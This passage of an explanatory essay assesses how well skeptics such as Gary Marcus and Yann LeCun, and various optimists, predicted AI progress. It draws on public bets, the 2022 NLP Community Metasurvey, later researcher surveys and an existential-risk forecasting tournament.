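LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, accepted neural networks but doubted that text could teach them enough. In *Yann LeCun*, an interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it. Anyone knows that the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, even if it were a GPT-5000.

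By 2023 chatbots were answering the question correctly, but this alone is weak evidence because LeCun's explanation was online by then. A better test is a related problem that he hadn't mentioned. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried some of Marcus's old prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 (*My Bet*, Astral Codex Ten). In one about a dining table too wide for a doorway, the original GPT-3 had suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw, while the newer version, which had never trained on images, suggested taking the legs off the table.

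LeCun may well have been right that hardly anyone writes down what happens to an object on a moving table, but he wrongly assumed that a model can learn only what is written explicitly. People often write about trays, carts and tablecloths, and a model can infer the general rule from those descriptions, much as the octopus could work out addition from examples.

### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

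Marcus set out his case in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a March 2022 essay for Nautilus. He argued that the scaling laws described how well a model predicts words, not how well it comprehends them. They were also only observations, like Moore's law for computer chips, and might stop holding. He wrote that models even larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. His deeper reason, which he had given since 1998, was that networks extrapolate poorly beyond their training data, unlike symbolic rules. He pointed to a 2021 contest in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon for every game, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one.

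The accuracy of Marcus's essay depends on which claim is read as its prediction. He wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits". GPT-4 came out a year later and was a very large improvement, so anyone who took the warning as a guide to 2023 would have been badly wrong. The word "may" means the sentence wasn't strictly refuted, though the title has no such hedge. If the prediction was that enlarging models would eventually bring smaller gains and that developers would need something else, it was much more accurate, but the evidence took almost three years to arrive.

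### The picture bet

The clearest result comes from a $100 bet between Alexander and Vitor. In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw everything a prompt mentioned but often combined the elements wrongly. Alexander wrote that he expected a few more months of research to fix this. Vitor replied that the failure came from the lack of "an actual internal world model" and that solving it was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a general intelligence.

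Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Scott Alexander's bet. On 1 June 2025, the best available image model would generate ten pictures for each of five prompts, such as "a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick". Alexander would win if at least one picture was right in every detail for at least three of the prompts.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who decided |
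|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 3, corrected to 1 | Alexander, then professional data labellers |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | the same labellers |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander, unofficially |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Gwern Branwen, the agreed judge |

Alexander announced after three months that he had won the bet. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran a data-labelling company, had his staff judge the pictures. They accepted only the cat in a top hat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim.

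The strictness mattered because a model that mostly fails could still pass by luck if it had ten attempts. If each picture has a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of ten is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. By June 2025 luck was no longer a plausible explanation, because ChatGPT got all five right on the first try.

Vitor therefore lost the bet, and his theory failed too, unless he argues that the model had acquired a world model or that the task never needed one. Alexander's original guess of a few months was also wrong, since success took at least two years. The bet also doesn't show that size alone was enough, because ChatGPT 4o generates images by a different method from DALL-E 2. When Alexander tried a longer prompt, with a fox, a raven, a key, a basketball and a newspaper headline, ChatGPT 4o still made mistakes. He compared this to a person trying to hold too many details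 in mind after hearing them once, though he admitted he couldn't prove it.

### The bet that Alexander turned down

Alexander had defended his side of the picture bet by looking at Marcus's record. In 2020 Marcus had published lists of simple questions that GPT-2 and then GPT-3 got wrong. Alexander gave a sample of them to a newer version of GPT-3. It correctly answered five to seven of nine questions that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked, and he gave it 4.5 out of six on questions that the original GPT-3 had failed. In one of those six, someone adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. The original GPT-3 had continued, "You are now dead." Marcus had used this example again in his March essay, and by June the newer model handled it sensibly.

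Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that specific errors had gone away but the kinds of error had not. He also passed on a good objection from his collaborator Ernest Davis, that Alexander had retested only questions the older model got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not decline. Suppose a model answers each question correctly half the time, at random. It will fail about six of twelve questions, and if it tries those six again, it will get about three right without having improved. When Davis reran the full set of questions on the newer model, he found some improvement, but much less than Alexander had.

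Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis would need only a day with GPT-4 to find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected the same thing. Both men were right about GPT-4, which couldn't reliably multiply three-digit numbers. Since both expected it to fail, its failures don't favor either side's theory.

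In the exchange, both sides gave probabilities, which is rare in this debate. Alexander gave a 60% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as flexible as a person) would require a further paradigm shift, and 34% that this would include deliberately adding symbolic systems. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus put the two at 90% and 80%. On the second question, Marcus's Brier score (lower is better) will be 0.64 and Alexander's 0.12 if AGI arrives without added symbols, or 0.04 and 0.44 if symbols turn out to be necessary. The forecasts can't be scored yet, and the two would first have to agree on what counts. Marcus pointed out that a system that was half language model and half symbolic would let both of them claim to have been right.

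He also promised to post a video admitting that he was wrong if "GPT-10", built just like GPT-3 but bigger, could understand whole novels and movies and tell people when to laugh. Developers stopped building systems that differ from GPT-3 only in size, so his promise may never be tested.

### Seven predictions about GPT-4

On Christmas Day 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Marcus published seven "dark predictions" in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*. He guaranteed that GPT-4 would amaze people and far surpass ChatGPT. But he had heard that it had essentially the same architecture as GPT-3, and he expected that such a system could not build internal models of how the world works.

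| Prediction | GPT-4 in 2023 | The best systems of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It will make foolish errors that are hard to anticipate | right | still true, though less often |
| Its physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning will be unreliable | right | wrong for much of mathematics |
| It will often state falsehoods fluently | right | still a problem |
| Programmers will not be able to connect it reliably to other software | partly right | mostly wrong, since agents run code and use tools |
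| It will not be a general intelligence | right | disputed |
| Getting it to follow human values will remain an unsolved problem | right | still unsolved |
| Language models will be only part of the eventual solution | too early to say | still open |

The predictions about GPT-4 held up well, and better than those of people who expected it to be close to general intelligence. They are much weaker evidence for the theory behind them, because a supporter of scaling could have agreed with most of the list, as Alexander's refusal to bet shows. Also, only a few of the predictions have anything like a threshold. "Fluent hallucinations will still be common" would be true of a model that invented a third of its facts and of one that invented 3%, although people would use the two very differently.

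Marcus's predictions for GPT-5 illustrate this problem. Shortly before the model's release in August 2025, he published *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, an edited version of his old essay in which he replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" and trimmed a few lines. He wrote that he had been "right on the money" the first time. Among the lines he cut was the prediction that the model wouldn't be trustworthy enough to give medical advice. He kept the prediction that mathematical reasoning would be unreliable, yet that same summer AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A reader couldn't have told from the two lists of predictions alone that anything had changed.

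### Bets still open

Marcus has made other predictions with clear tasks and deadlines. In May 2022 Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus answered with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, and offered to bet $100,000. His main reason for doubt was the "long tail" of rare situations. Systems that learn from data have few examples of each one, whereas people can reason about them. A Tesla had recently driven itself into a parked jet. He named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029, starting with those most people find easiest:

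1. Watch a movie and say accurately what is going on.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motivation.
3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
5. Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs from the literature into a form a program can check.

Musk would win if AI did at least three of the tasks. Within a week others had joined in, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) raised the offer in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Musk never accepted. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three. This condition fits a bet about general intelligence, but it makes the test harder than originally worded.

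By January 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. AI has made the most progress on the fifth task, which calls for translating "arbitrary proofs". GPT-6 Astra translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, but that is only one proof. Whether AI has achieved the movie, novel and code tasks depends on how strictly a judge reads "accurately" and "reliably". The kitchen task looks furthest off, even though many teenagers can do it and the proof task needs the most human expertise. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, which covers another bet of that period, shows the same order. AI achieved its benchmark and mathematics items while the dishwashing robot and the nearly faultless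 self-driving Tesla were still out of reach. Marcus's worry about rare situations seems to fit physical work much better than mathematics.

Marcus's other open bet, made in December 2024, is against Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At these odds, the bet favors Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%. The Metaculus forecasters put it at 17%.

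Three of the ten tasks are to write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays and make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement. If AI does the other seven tasks but none of these, Marcus still wins the bet. Brundage could argue that AI's mathematical results in 2026 meet the last one, but the judges would have to decide whether a proof is a scientific discovery and whether OpenAI's staff were too involved.

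The mathematician Daniel Litt, annoyed by claims that AI would soon do everyone's job, bet in 2025 that AI would not write a paper good enough for a leading mathematics journal. He had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

### Marcus's defense

In early 2025 Marcus argued in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that events had vindicated his "wall" essay. His strongest point was that pure scaling had still not produced a model that deserved the name GPT-5, despite enormous spending on data and computation since GPT-4. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had said much what Marcus said in 2022, that the scaling laws were not physical laws. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), Marcus added that Grok 3, a model from Musk's company, had used 15 times as much computation as Grok 2 and still gave him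 a confident account of an earthquake in Montana that had never happened. OpenAI's disappointing GPT-4.5 came out about a week later.

He was right that returns to pretraining had slowed and that developers had turned to a new technique, reasoning models. He also counted this technique as a partial success for neurosymbolic AI, because DeepSeek had used rules to check its model's answers during training. That is a stretch, since the rules only check whether an answer is right and don't do any of the model's reasoning. His point that companies would end up with similar models and compete on price also held up, but by his own account he didn't spell it out until around late 2023, so it can't count as a prediction from March 2022.

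Marcus's one concession was that his essay "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work". Deep Research was an OpenAI tool that searched the web and wrote long reports. He still thought its invented numbers and muddled dates were just the kinds of error he had warned about.

Marcus's claim about reliability can be tested on newer systems without settling what counts as scaling. He expected longer reasoning to help in mathematics and coding, where developers can check answers automatically, but thought it unlikely to work well in the open-ended real world. The Remote Labor Index tests this fairly directly by giving AI agents freelance projects that people had paid for and measuring how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported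 scores of 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

Part of Marcus's claim still holds. Astra was skilled at mathematics but fell short of a professional on about four in five freelance projects, as one would expect if these systems do best where a program can check the answer. Even with Fable 5.2, a client with three projects would get good results on all of them only about 7% of the time (0.413³), if the outcomes were independent. But the best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the gains would stay in mathematics and code. The index also doesn't show whether a project failed because the agent made things up, as Marcus would expect, or because its work was just mediocre.

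### The optimists' record

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, told a conference in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Marcus opened his 2022 essay with this remark and replied that not a single radiologist had been replaced. Hinton had predicted better performance, not replacement, and a hospital might keep radiologists even if software read scans more accurately. But his advice to stop training them makes sense only if the jobs were going to disappear, and by 2021 they clearly hadn't. According to Marcus, the consensus was that radiology had proved harder for machine learning than it looked.

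Musk's predictions have been less accurate. He said in 2015 that fully self-driving cars were two years away and, according to Marcus, repeated much the same forecast every year. In 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against this, and wrote in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor had raised the stake to $10 million. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts for that year, marks Musk's as mostly false.

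The same review includes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so he scores 0.36. But OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026, less than nine months after his deadline, so his forecast gave a better idea of what was coming than most correct predictions of failure did. A skeptic would have won a bet against a solution in 2025 but lost one against a solution this decade.

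Some of the best-known optimistic statements can't be scored. In May 2022, for example, Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" without specifying a task or date.

### Famous predictions are not a sample

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven forecasts, all five optimistic. Only one had come true, a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included forecasts by Hinton and Musk. This tally may make optimists look worse than they were, because people choose which predictions to remember, and a confident prediction that fails makes a better story than a careful one that succeeds.

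The effect can be large. Suppose 900 of 1,000 predictions come true. If a correct prediction has a 1% chance of becoming famous and a wrong one has a 5% chance, nine correct and five wrong ones will be famous. Someone who knows only the famous ones will think forecasters are wrong 36% of the time, when the real figure is 10%.

The skeptics' record is also a selective sample. LeCun's table example is famous because it failed so quickly, while people who had correct expectations but didn't publish them left nothing to quote. Most of the other predictions come from Marcus, so they are better evidence about one prolific writer than about everyone who shared his theory. Bets are even more selective, since they happen only when two people disagree strongly enough to risk money and can agree on terms.

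A fairer method is to ask a whole group the same questions before anyone knows the answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* does this for a set of benchmarks. The forecasters overestimated progress on at least one of them, SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. They expected scores close to 90% by the end of the year, and the best models reached about 80%.

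## Did researchers who held these theories expect less from AI?

Researchers who held these theories seem to have expected somewhat less from AI, judging by surveys. In mid-2022, about six months before ChatGPT, language researchers who doubted that a text-trained model could ever understand language were also less likely to think that large models were bringing AGI closer. But the correlation was weak, and nobody asked these researchers what they expected AI to be able to do by a given date.

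### The NLP Community Metasurvey

In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and ten colleagues, including Sam Bowman, surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Michael had written about Bender and Koller's octopus in 2020. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reported the answers to 32 statements about disputed questions in the field. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each statement, or say that it was ill-posed or that they didn't know enough. There was no neutral answer. They also guessed what percentage of people in the field would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. These guesses made the survey a "metasurvey", because they measured what researchers believed about each other's beliefs.

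Michael and colleagues aimed to survey active researchers, defined as people with at least two papers in the past three years at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They counted 6,323 such people. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met the definition, or about 5% of all active researchers. The results cover only these 327.

With a sample this size, chance alone could move an even split by about five percentage points either way. The unrepresentative mix of respondents is a bigger worry. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members, while people from Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Nearly three-quarters of respondents worked in academia, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter. Answers to at least one of the central questions differed by location, with 61% of Americans but only 31%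 of Europeans thinking that a text-only model could understand language.

### Views on scaling

The table lists slightly shortened versions of the statements most relevant to scaling. It counts weak agreement as agreement and leaves out people who took neither side.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| With resources that could exist this century, scaling up "established existing techniques" will be enough to solve practically any important real-world NLP problem | 17% |
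| "Discrete general-purpose representations of language structure grounded in linguistic theory" will be necessary to solve some important NLP problems | 50% |
| "Expert-designed strong inductive biases", such as universal grammar or symbolic systems, will be necessary to solve some important NLP problems | 51% |
| At least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 will probably take clear inspiration from the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science | 61% |
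| Some model trained only on text, given enough data and computation, could understand language "in some non-trivial sense" | 51% |
| Some model trained on other data too, such as images, could do so | 67% |
| Recent large-scale modelling is a significant step toward AGI | 57% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% |

Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree with the first statement, but only 17% did. This was the largest error in the survey. They also underestimated support for the three statements about linguistic structure, inductive biases and the systems of 2030 by 12 to 19 points. Some of this error is to be expected if people guess near the middle when they are unsure. But doubt about scaling was the usual view among the field's academics in 2022, and many of the doubters seem to have thought that about half of their colleagues disagreed with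 them.

The first statement is so strong that rejecting it says little about how far someone expected models to get. A researcher could expect scaled-up models to translate, summarize and write programs as well as people do, and still disagree because one important problem would be left over. Simple arithmetic shows that many respondents held a mixed view of some kind. If 83% rejected the statement and 57% thought that recent progress was a significant step toward AGI, at least 40% must have done both. (These overlaps are approximate, because a few people took no side on one question or the other.)

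Belief in linguistic structure can't account for all the doubt. Since 83% rejected the scaling statement and only 50% thought explicit linguistic structure necessary, at least 33% of respondents had some other reason. Some of them may have had different inductive biases in mind. Others may have expected hard problems to require new ideas, which is closer to caution than to a theory of language.

### How closely did the beliefs go together?

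Michael and colleagues measured the relationships with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks respondents by how strongly they agree with each of two statements and compares the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means there is no tendency either way.

| Belief | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A text-only model could understand language | Recent progress is moving us toward AGI | +0.42 |
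| A text-only model could understand language | Scaling will solve practically any important NLP problem | +0.30 |
| A text-only model could understand language | Linguistic structure is necessary | −0.38 |
| A text-only model could understand language | The field focuses too much on scale | −0.35 |
| Linguistic structure is necessary | The field focuses too much on scale | +0.34 |
| The carbon footprint of large models is a major concern | The field focuses too much on scale | +0.38 |
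| Private firms have too much influence | The field focuses too much on scale | +0.43 |

To simplify, suppose that two yes-or-no questions each divide a group in half, and that the correlation between the answers is −0.38. Then 31% of the people who think linguistic structure is necessary would also think that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 69% of everyone else. That is a large difference, but almost a third of each half would still go against the overall pattern. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that goes with the other, which is about 14% for −0.38, 18% for +0.42 and 9% for +0.30. These correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, since with this many respondents anything beyond 0.11 in either direction was statistically significant.

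The correlation of −0.38 is between two theoretical views, one about built-in structure and one about understanding. It shows that people who accepted one of the doubts tended to accept the other, but not that they expected less from AI. The correlations of +0.42 and +0.30 are more direct evidence about expectations, because each is between a view about understanding and a view about progress. Based on these, people who accepted the octopus argument were probably less optimistic than people who rejected it, but their view of the argument would not have reliably predicted their view of progress.

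Complaints about too much focus on scale are weaker evidence still. They are about how a field should spend its effort, and people had reasons for them unrelated to whether scaling would work. The complaint correlated with worries about private firms' influence and about carbon emissions at least as strongly as with either theoretical view. A researcher certain that a model a hundred times larger would reason well could still have disliked that only a few companies could afford to build it.

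### Attitudes are not forecasts

These results leave a large gap because almost all the statements are about attitudes, and none is a prediction about whether AI will be able to do a particular task by a particular date. The scaling statement has a deadline of sorts, the end of the century, but people could argue indefinitely over what counts as practically solving a problem.

The survey included a few predictions with dates. The one about the most-cited systems of 2030 will be fairly easy to check. Michael and colleagues were surprised that so many respondents agreed with it, because they thought the leading systems of 2022 took little more from cognitive science than a rough idea of neurons, attention and tokens. The survey also asked about an "NLP winter", in which funding and jobs would fall by at least half from their peak. About 30% of respondents expected one within 10 years and 62%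 within 30. They may have expected progress to stall, but they might equally have expected a few rich companies to take over the work, or NLP to merge into the rest of AI.

The correlations also don't show which belief came first, and several explanations would produce the same +0.42. A linguist may have concluded from theory that models could not understand language and therefore expected little of them. Someone else may have been impressed by GPT-3 and dropped a theory that seemed to rule it out. A third factor could also have shaped both views, such as working near the laboratories building the models, or liking or disliking the people on the other side. Michael and colleagues suggest treating the answers as something between sincere beliefs and signals of where a respondent stood relative to prevailing opinion.

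### Were there two camps?

The correlations suggest two types of researcher: optimists, who think that models can understand language and that scaling is the way to make progress, and pessimists, who think neither and would rather learn from linguistics. To test how well these types fit the respondents, Michael and colleagues applied principal component analysis to 101 items covering respondents' backgrounds and opinions. This method finds the weighted combination of answers on which respondents differ most, then the next most important combination, and so on.

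The first combination, which Michael and colleagues called "Scaling Maximalism", did match the optimist and the pessimist. The two answers about understanding contributed most to it, followed by those on carbon emissions, the focus on scale, and linguistic structure. This combination explained 11.7% of the variation between respondents, and the next explained 5.5%. If the items had been unrelated, the first combination would have explained only about 2 or 3%, so the division was real. But it took 34 combinations to account for 80% of the variation, and Michael and colleagues warned that "individuals cannot be cleanly split into these camps".

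Public arguments were mostly between people near the two extremes, such as Gary Marcus and Gwern Branwen, whose views on understanding, scale and symbols each formed a coherent position. Most researchers held combinations of views that matched neither position. An account of the skeptics' beliefs that relies on the best-known skeptics will therefore overstate how much of the field's doubt came from a single theory.

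### Surveys after ChatGPT

Two and a half years later, models had improved greatly, but most researchers surveyed were still doubtful. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports 303 complete survey responses, collected between November 2024 and January 2025 from people in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent, and about 40% thought future systems based on similar technology would be.

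More than 80% of respondents considered generalization, adaptability and reasoning relevant to intelligence. When asked what current systems lacked, 59% chose reasoning, 55% adaptability and 54% generalization. Fodor and Pylyshyn, Lake, and Chollet had said networks would struggle with similar abilities. OpenAI's o1 was already available, and o3 got its high score on Chollet's puzzles while the survey was still open.

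Skepticism varied among the fields that produced theories of language and mind, although one might expect these fields to be the most skeptical if their theories had caused the doubt. Computational linguists fit that expectation, with 86% denying that current systems were intelligent. But cognitive scientists were among the least skeptical, with about 45% agreeing that the systems were intelligent. Højer and colleagues found no significant differences between fields in their views of future systems, though the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a real difference. The computational linguists' low opinion of existing systems did not clearly lead them to expect less of later ones.

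Students were also more likely than senior researchers to think current systems were intelligent (about 56% compared with roughly 23%). Senior researchers had spent longer with the theories, but they had also seen more waves of hype, and the survey can't separate the two effects. People whose goal was to build intelligent systems were more likely to think that current systems were intelligent and that future ones would be. They may have chosen that goal because they already thought it was achievable.

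Only about a third of respondents ticked "understanding" as something current systems lacked. Højer and colleagues treat this as a change since the even split of 2022, but the comparison is weak because the 2022 statement was about whether any text-only model could ever understand language, whereas the later question was about existing systems, many of which had trained on more than text. Respondents may also have left the box unticked without believing that current systems understand. As Højer and colleagues note, 47% did not tick "embodiment", although ChatGPT has no body. Some of them may have considered embodiment irrelevant, and some respondents may have thought the same about understanding.

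The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked more directly about scaling when it surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Two-thirds of them were mainly in academia, and about a fifth were students. Of the respondents, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. This result attracted the most attention, including in Fortune (2025).

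The small gap between the 17% who believed in scaling in 2022 and the remaining 24% doesn't show that ChatGPT hardly changed anyone's mind, because both the questions and the respondents were different. AGI is a much higher bar than solving NLP problems, and by early 2025 "current approaches" could include reasoning models, which did not exist in 2022. Respondents to the AAAI survey also chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI, so each topic attracted its own group of interested people.

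The answers about reasoning came closest to expressing a theory as a number. Respondents estimated the minimum share of symbolic techniques AI would need for human-level reasoning. About 62% said at least half, and about 25% said at least three-quarters. "Half" is hard to interpret because nobody has agreed on whether to count lines of code, computation or ideas. But four months after the report, AI systems reached the Mathematical Olympiad's gold-medal standard without a proof checker. Unless human-level reasoning means much more than solving hard mathematics problems, the majority set the minimum far too high.

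### Forecasts without theories

Other surveys have asked researchers when they expect advances in AI, but not which theories they hold. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of machine-learning researchers from late 2019, a few months before GPT-3. In aggregate, the respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, and they also forecast several nearer milestones. Nobody can now tell whether those who expected the slowest progress were the ones who thought that networks lacked systematicity or grounding.

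At a 2024 workshop on AGI, 37% of the researchers who answered a poll thought AGI was more than 20 years away. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) suggests that they might have doubted the current approach or thought the field still lacked a basic understanding of intelligence. This is a guess, but a second poll question could have tested whether such views were linked to longer forecasts.

In interviews in 2019 and early 2020, 25 experts from AI, psychology, neuroscience, philosophy and mathematics explained in detail what they thought deep learning could not do, but the interviewer deliberately did not ask for numerical predictions. The pessimists tended to say that essential insights were missing, while the optimists thought that abilities such as planning might emerge from scale.

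In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat whether current approaches will scale as one of the main sources of disagreement over AGI. They report that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Different theories or different temperaments could explain this. They recommend finding out whether experts disagree about facts, theoretical models or values, which existing surveys mostly do not do.

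Their review also shows why it would be hard to detect the effect of theory by comparing surveys. In a recent survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labor, which sounds like a similar target, was 2116. Even with a single definition, reframing the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. If skeptics and optimists answered differently worded questions, the wording could easily hide any difference their theories made.

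### A study that could settle the matter

None of these surveys pairs the same people's theories with their dated, numerical forecasts. A study that did so would need five things:

1. Questions about theory that keep the principle apart from the bridge premise. A researcher would say how likely it is that a text-only model can understand language, and separately how likely it is that a system without understanding could summarize a novel accurately.
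2. Forecasts from the same researchers, specific enough to score.
3. Comparison forecasts that the theories say nothing about, such as the price of computer chips. A generally pessimistic person would give low estimates for both kinds of progress, whereas someone with a theory-driven doubt would do so only where the theory applies.
4. Repeated rounds with the same people, to see whether theories or forecasts change first.
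5. An experiment within the survey. A random half of the group would read a good argument against one of the theories, with no news about what models can do. If their forecasts rose more than everyone else's, a change of theory would have caused the rise.

The first three would not need a huge sample. Suppose that individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between those who hold a theory and those who don't. By a standard rule of thumb, the number needed in each group is:

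n ≈ 16 × (25/10)² = 100

The 2022 survey had 327 respondents, who split almost evenly on questions about linguistic structure, inductive biases and understanding. A few more questions about what AI would be able to do by specific dates would probably have been enough to show whether the respondents who held these theories expected less from it.

Such a study could also show how much of a group's error came from theory. Suppose half of the researchers hold a theory and give an achievement a 30% chance, the other half give it 50%, and AI then succeeds. The group's average forecast was 40%, which is 60 points too low. If the theory's supporters had forecast like everyone else, the average would have been 50%. The theory would therefore account for 10 points of the error, and the other 50 would come from something both halves had in common.

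It is too late to collect forecasts from 2022 without hindsight, but researchers could still run a partial test. Michael and colleagues let survey respondents identify themselves for follow-up, and those who did have theoretical views on record from before ChatGPT. If they now made forecasts about something unsettled, such as household robots, researchers could check within a few years whether the respondents' earlier views predicted their forecasting errors.

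## How much of the underprediction did theory cause?

Theory caused part of the underprediction only if forecasts would have been higher without it. We can't test this directly, but in 2022 some people with little stake in theories of language or mind also forecast AI progress, and they had incentives to be accurate. If they expected as little progress as the specialists did, something other than theory can produce the same mistake.

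### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were specialists in these subjects. Others were superforecasters, generalists who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitics and economics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results:

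| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (problems from school math contests) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams, up to professional level) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

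The forecasts in the first three rows are better than they look. They presumably give the chance of a score at least as high as the one AI reached. An unbiased forecaster would give such scores a 50% chance on average, not 100%, because half of all results should land above the forecaster's median. By that standard, the experts were about right on QuALITY and moderately low on the other two tests, while the superforecasters were much too low on all three. The Olympiad question asked for the year AI would win a gold medal, and both groups were far off by the same standard.

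The superforecasters gave these results about 40% of the probability that the experts did. If theories of language and mind had been the main reason people expected too little, the experts should have given the lower probabilities, because they knew those theories better.

The climate questions suggest that the gap between the groups arose simply because superforecasters expected less technical progress than experts in both fields. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Expecting less progress therefore made superforecasters more accurate than experts about the climate, though it made them less accurate about AI.

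Expecting little change is a sensible habit for forecasters who are scored on many kinds of question, and they can pick it up without having a view about compositionality. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend.

But caution can't fully explain the underprediction, because both groups were too optimistic about climate technology and too pessimistic about AI. Theory is one possible reason people underestimated AI in particular, but not the only one.

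### Why the comparison is not decisive

The institute did not sort its experts by the theory they held. A tournament about existential risk is likely to attract people who take advanced AI seriously, and probably few who think of language models as stochastic parrots. A panel of computational linguists who accepted the octopus argument might have given lower numbers than the superforecasters. The samples were also small. Only five to nine AI experts answered the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

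The experts may also have had more recent information. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters saw only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Around the time these forecasts were due, Google's language model Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, suggests in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the experts may have done better simply because they heard about Minerva in time. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts a lot. So an expert whose theory lowered their forecast could still have beaten a superforecaster who had missed the announcement.

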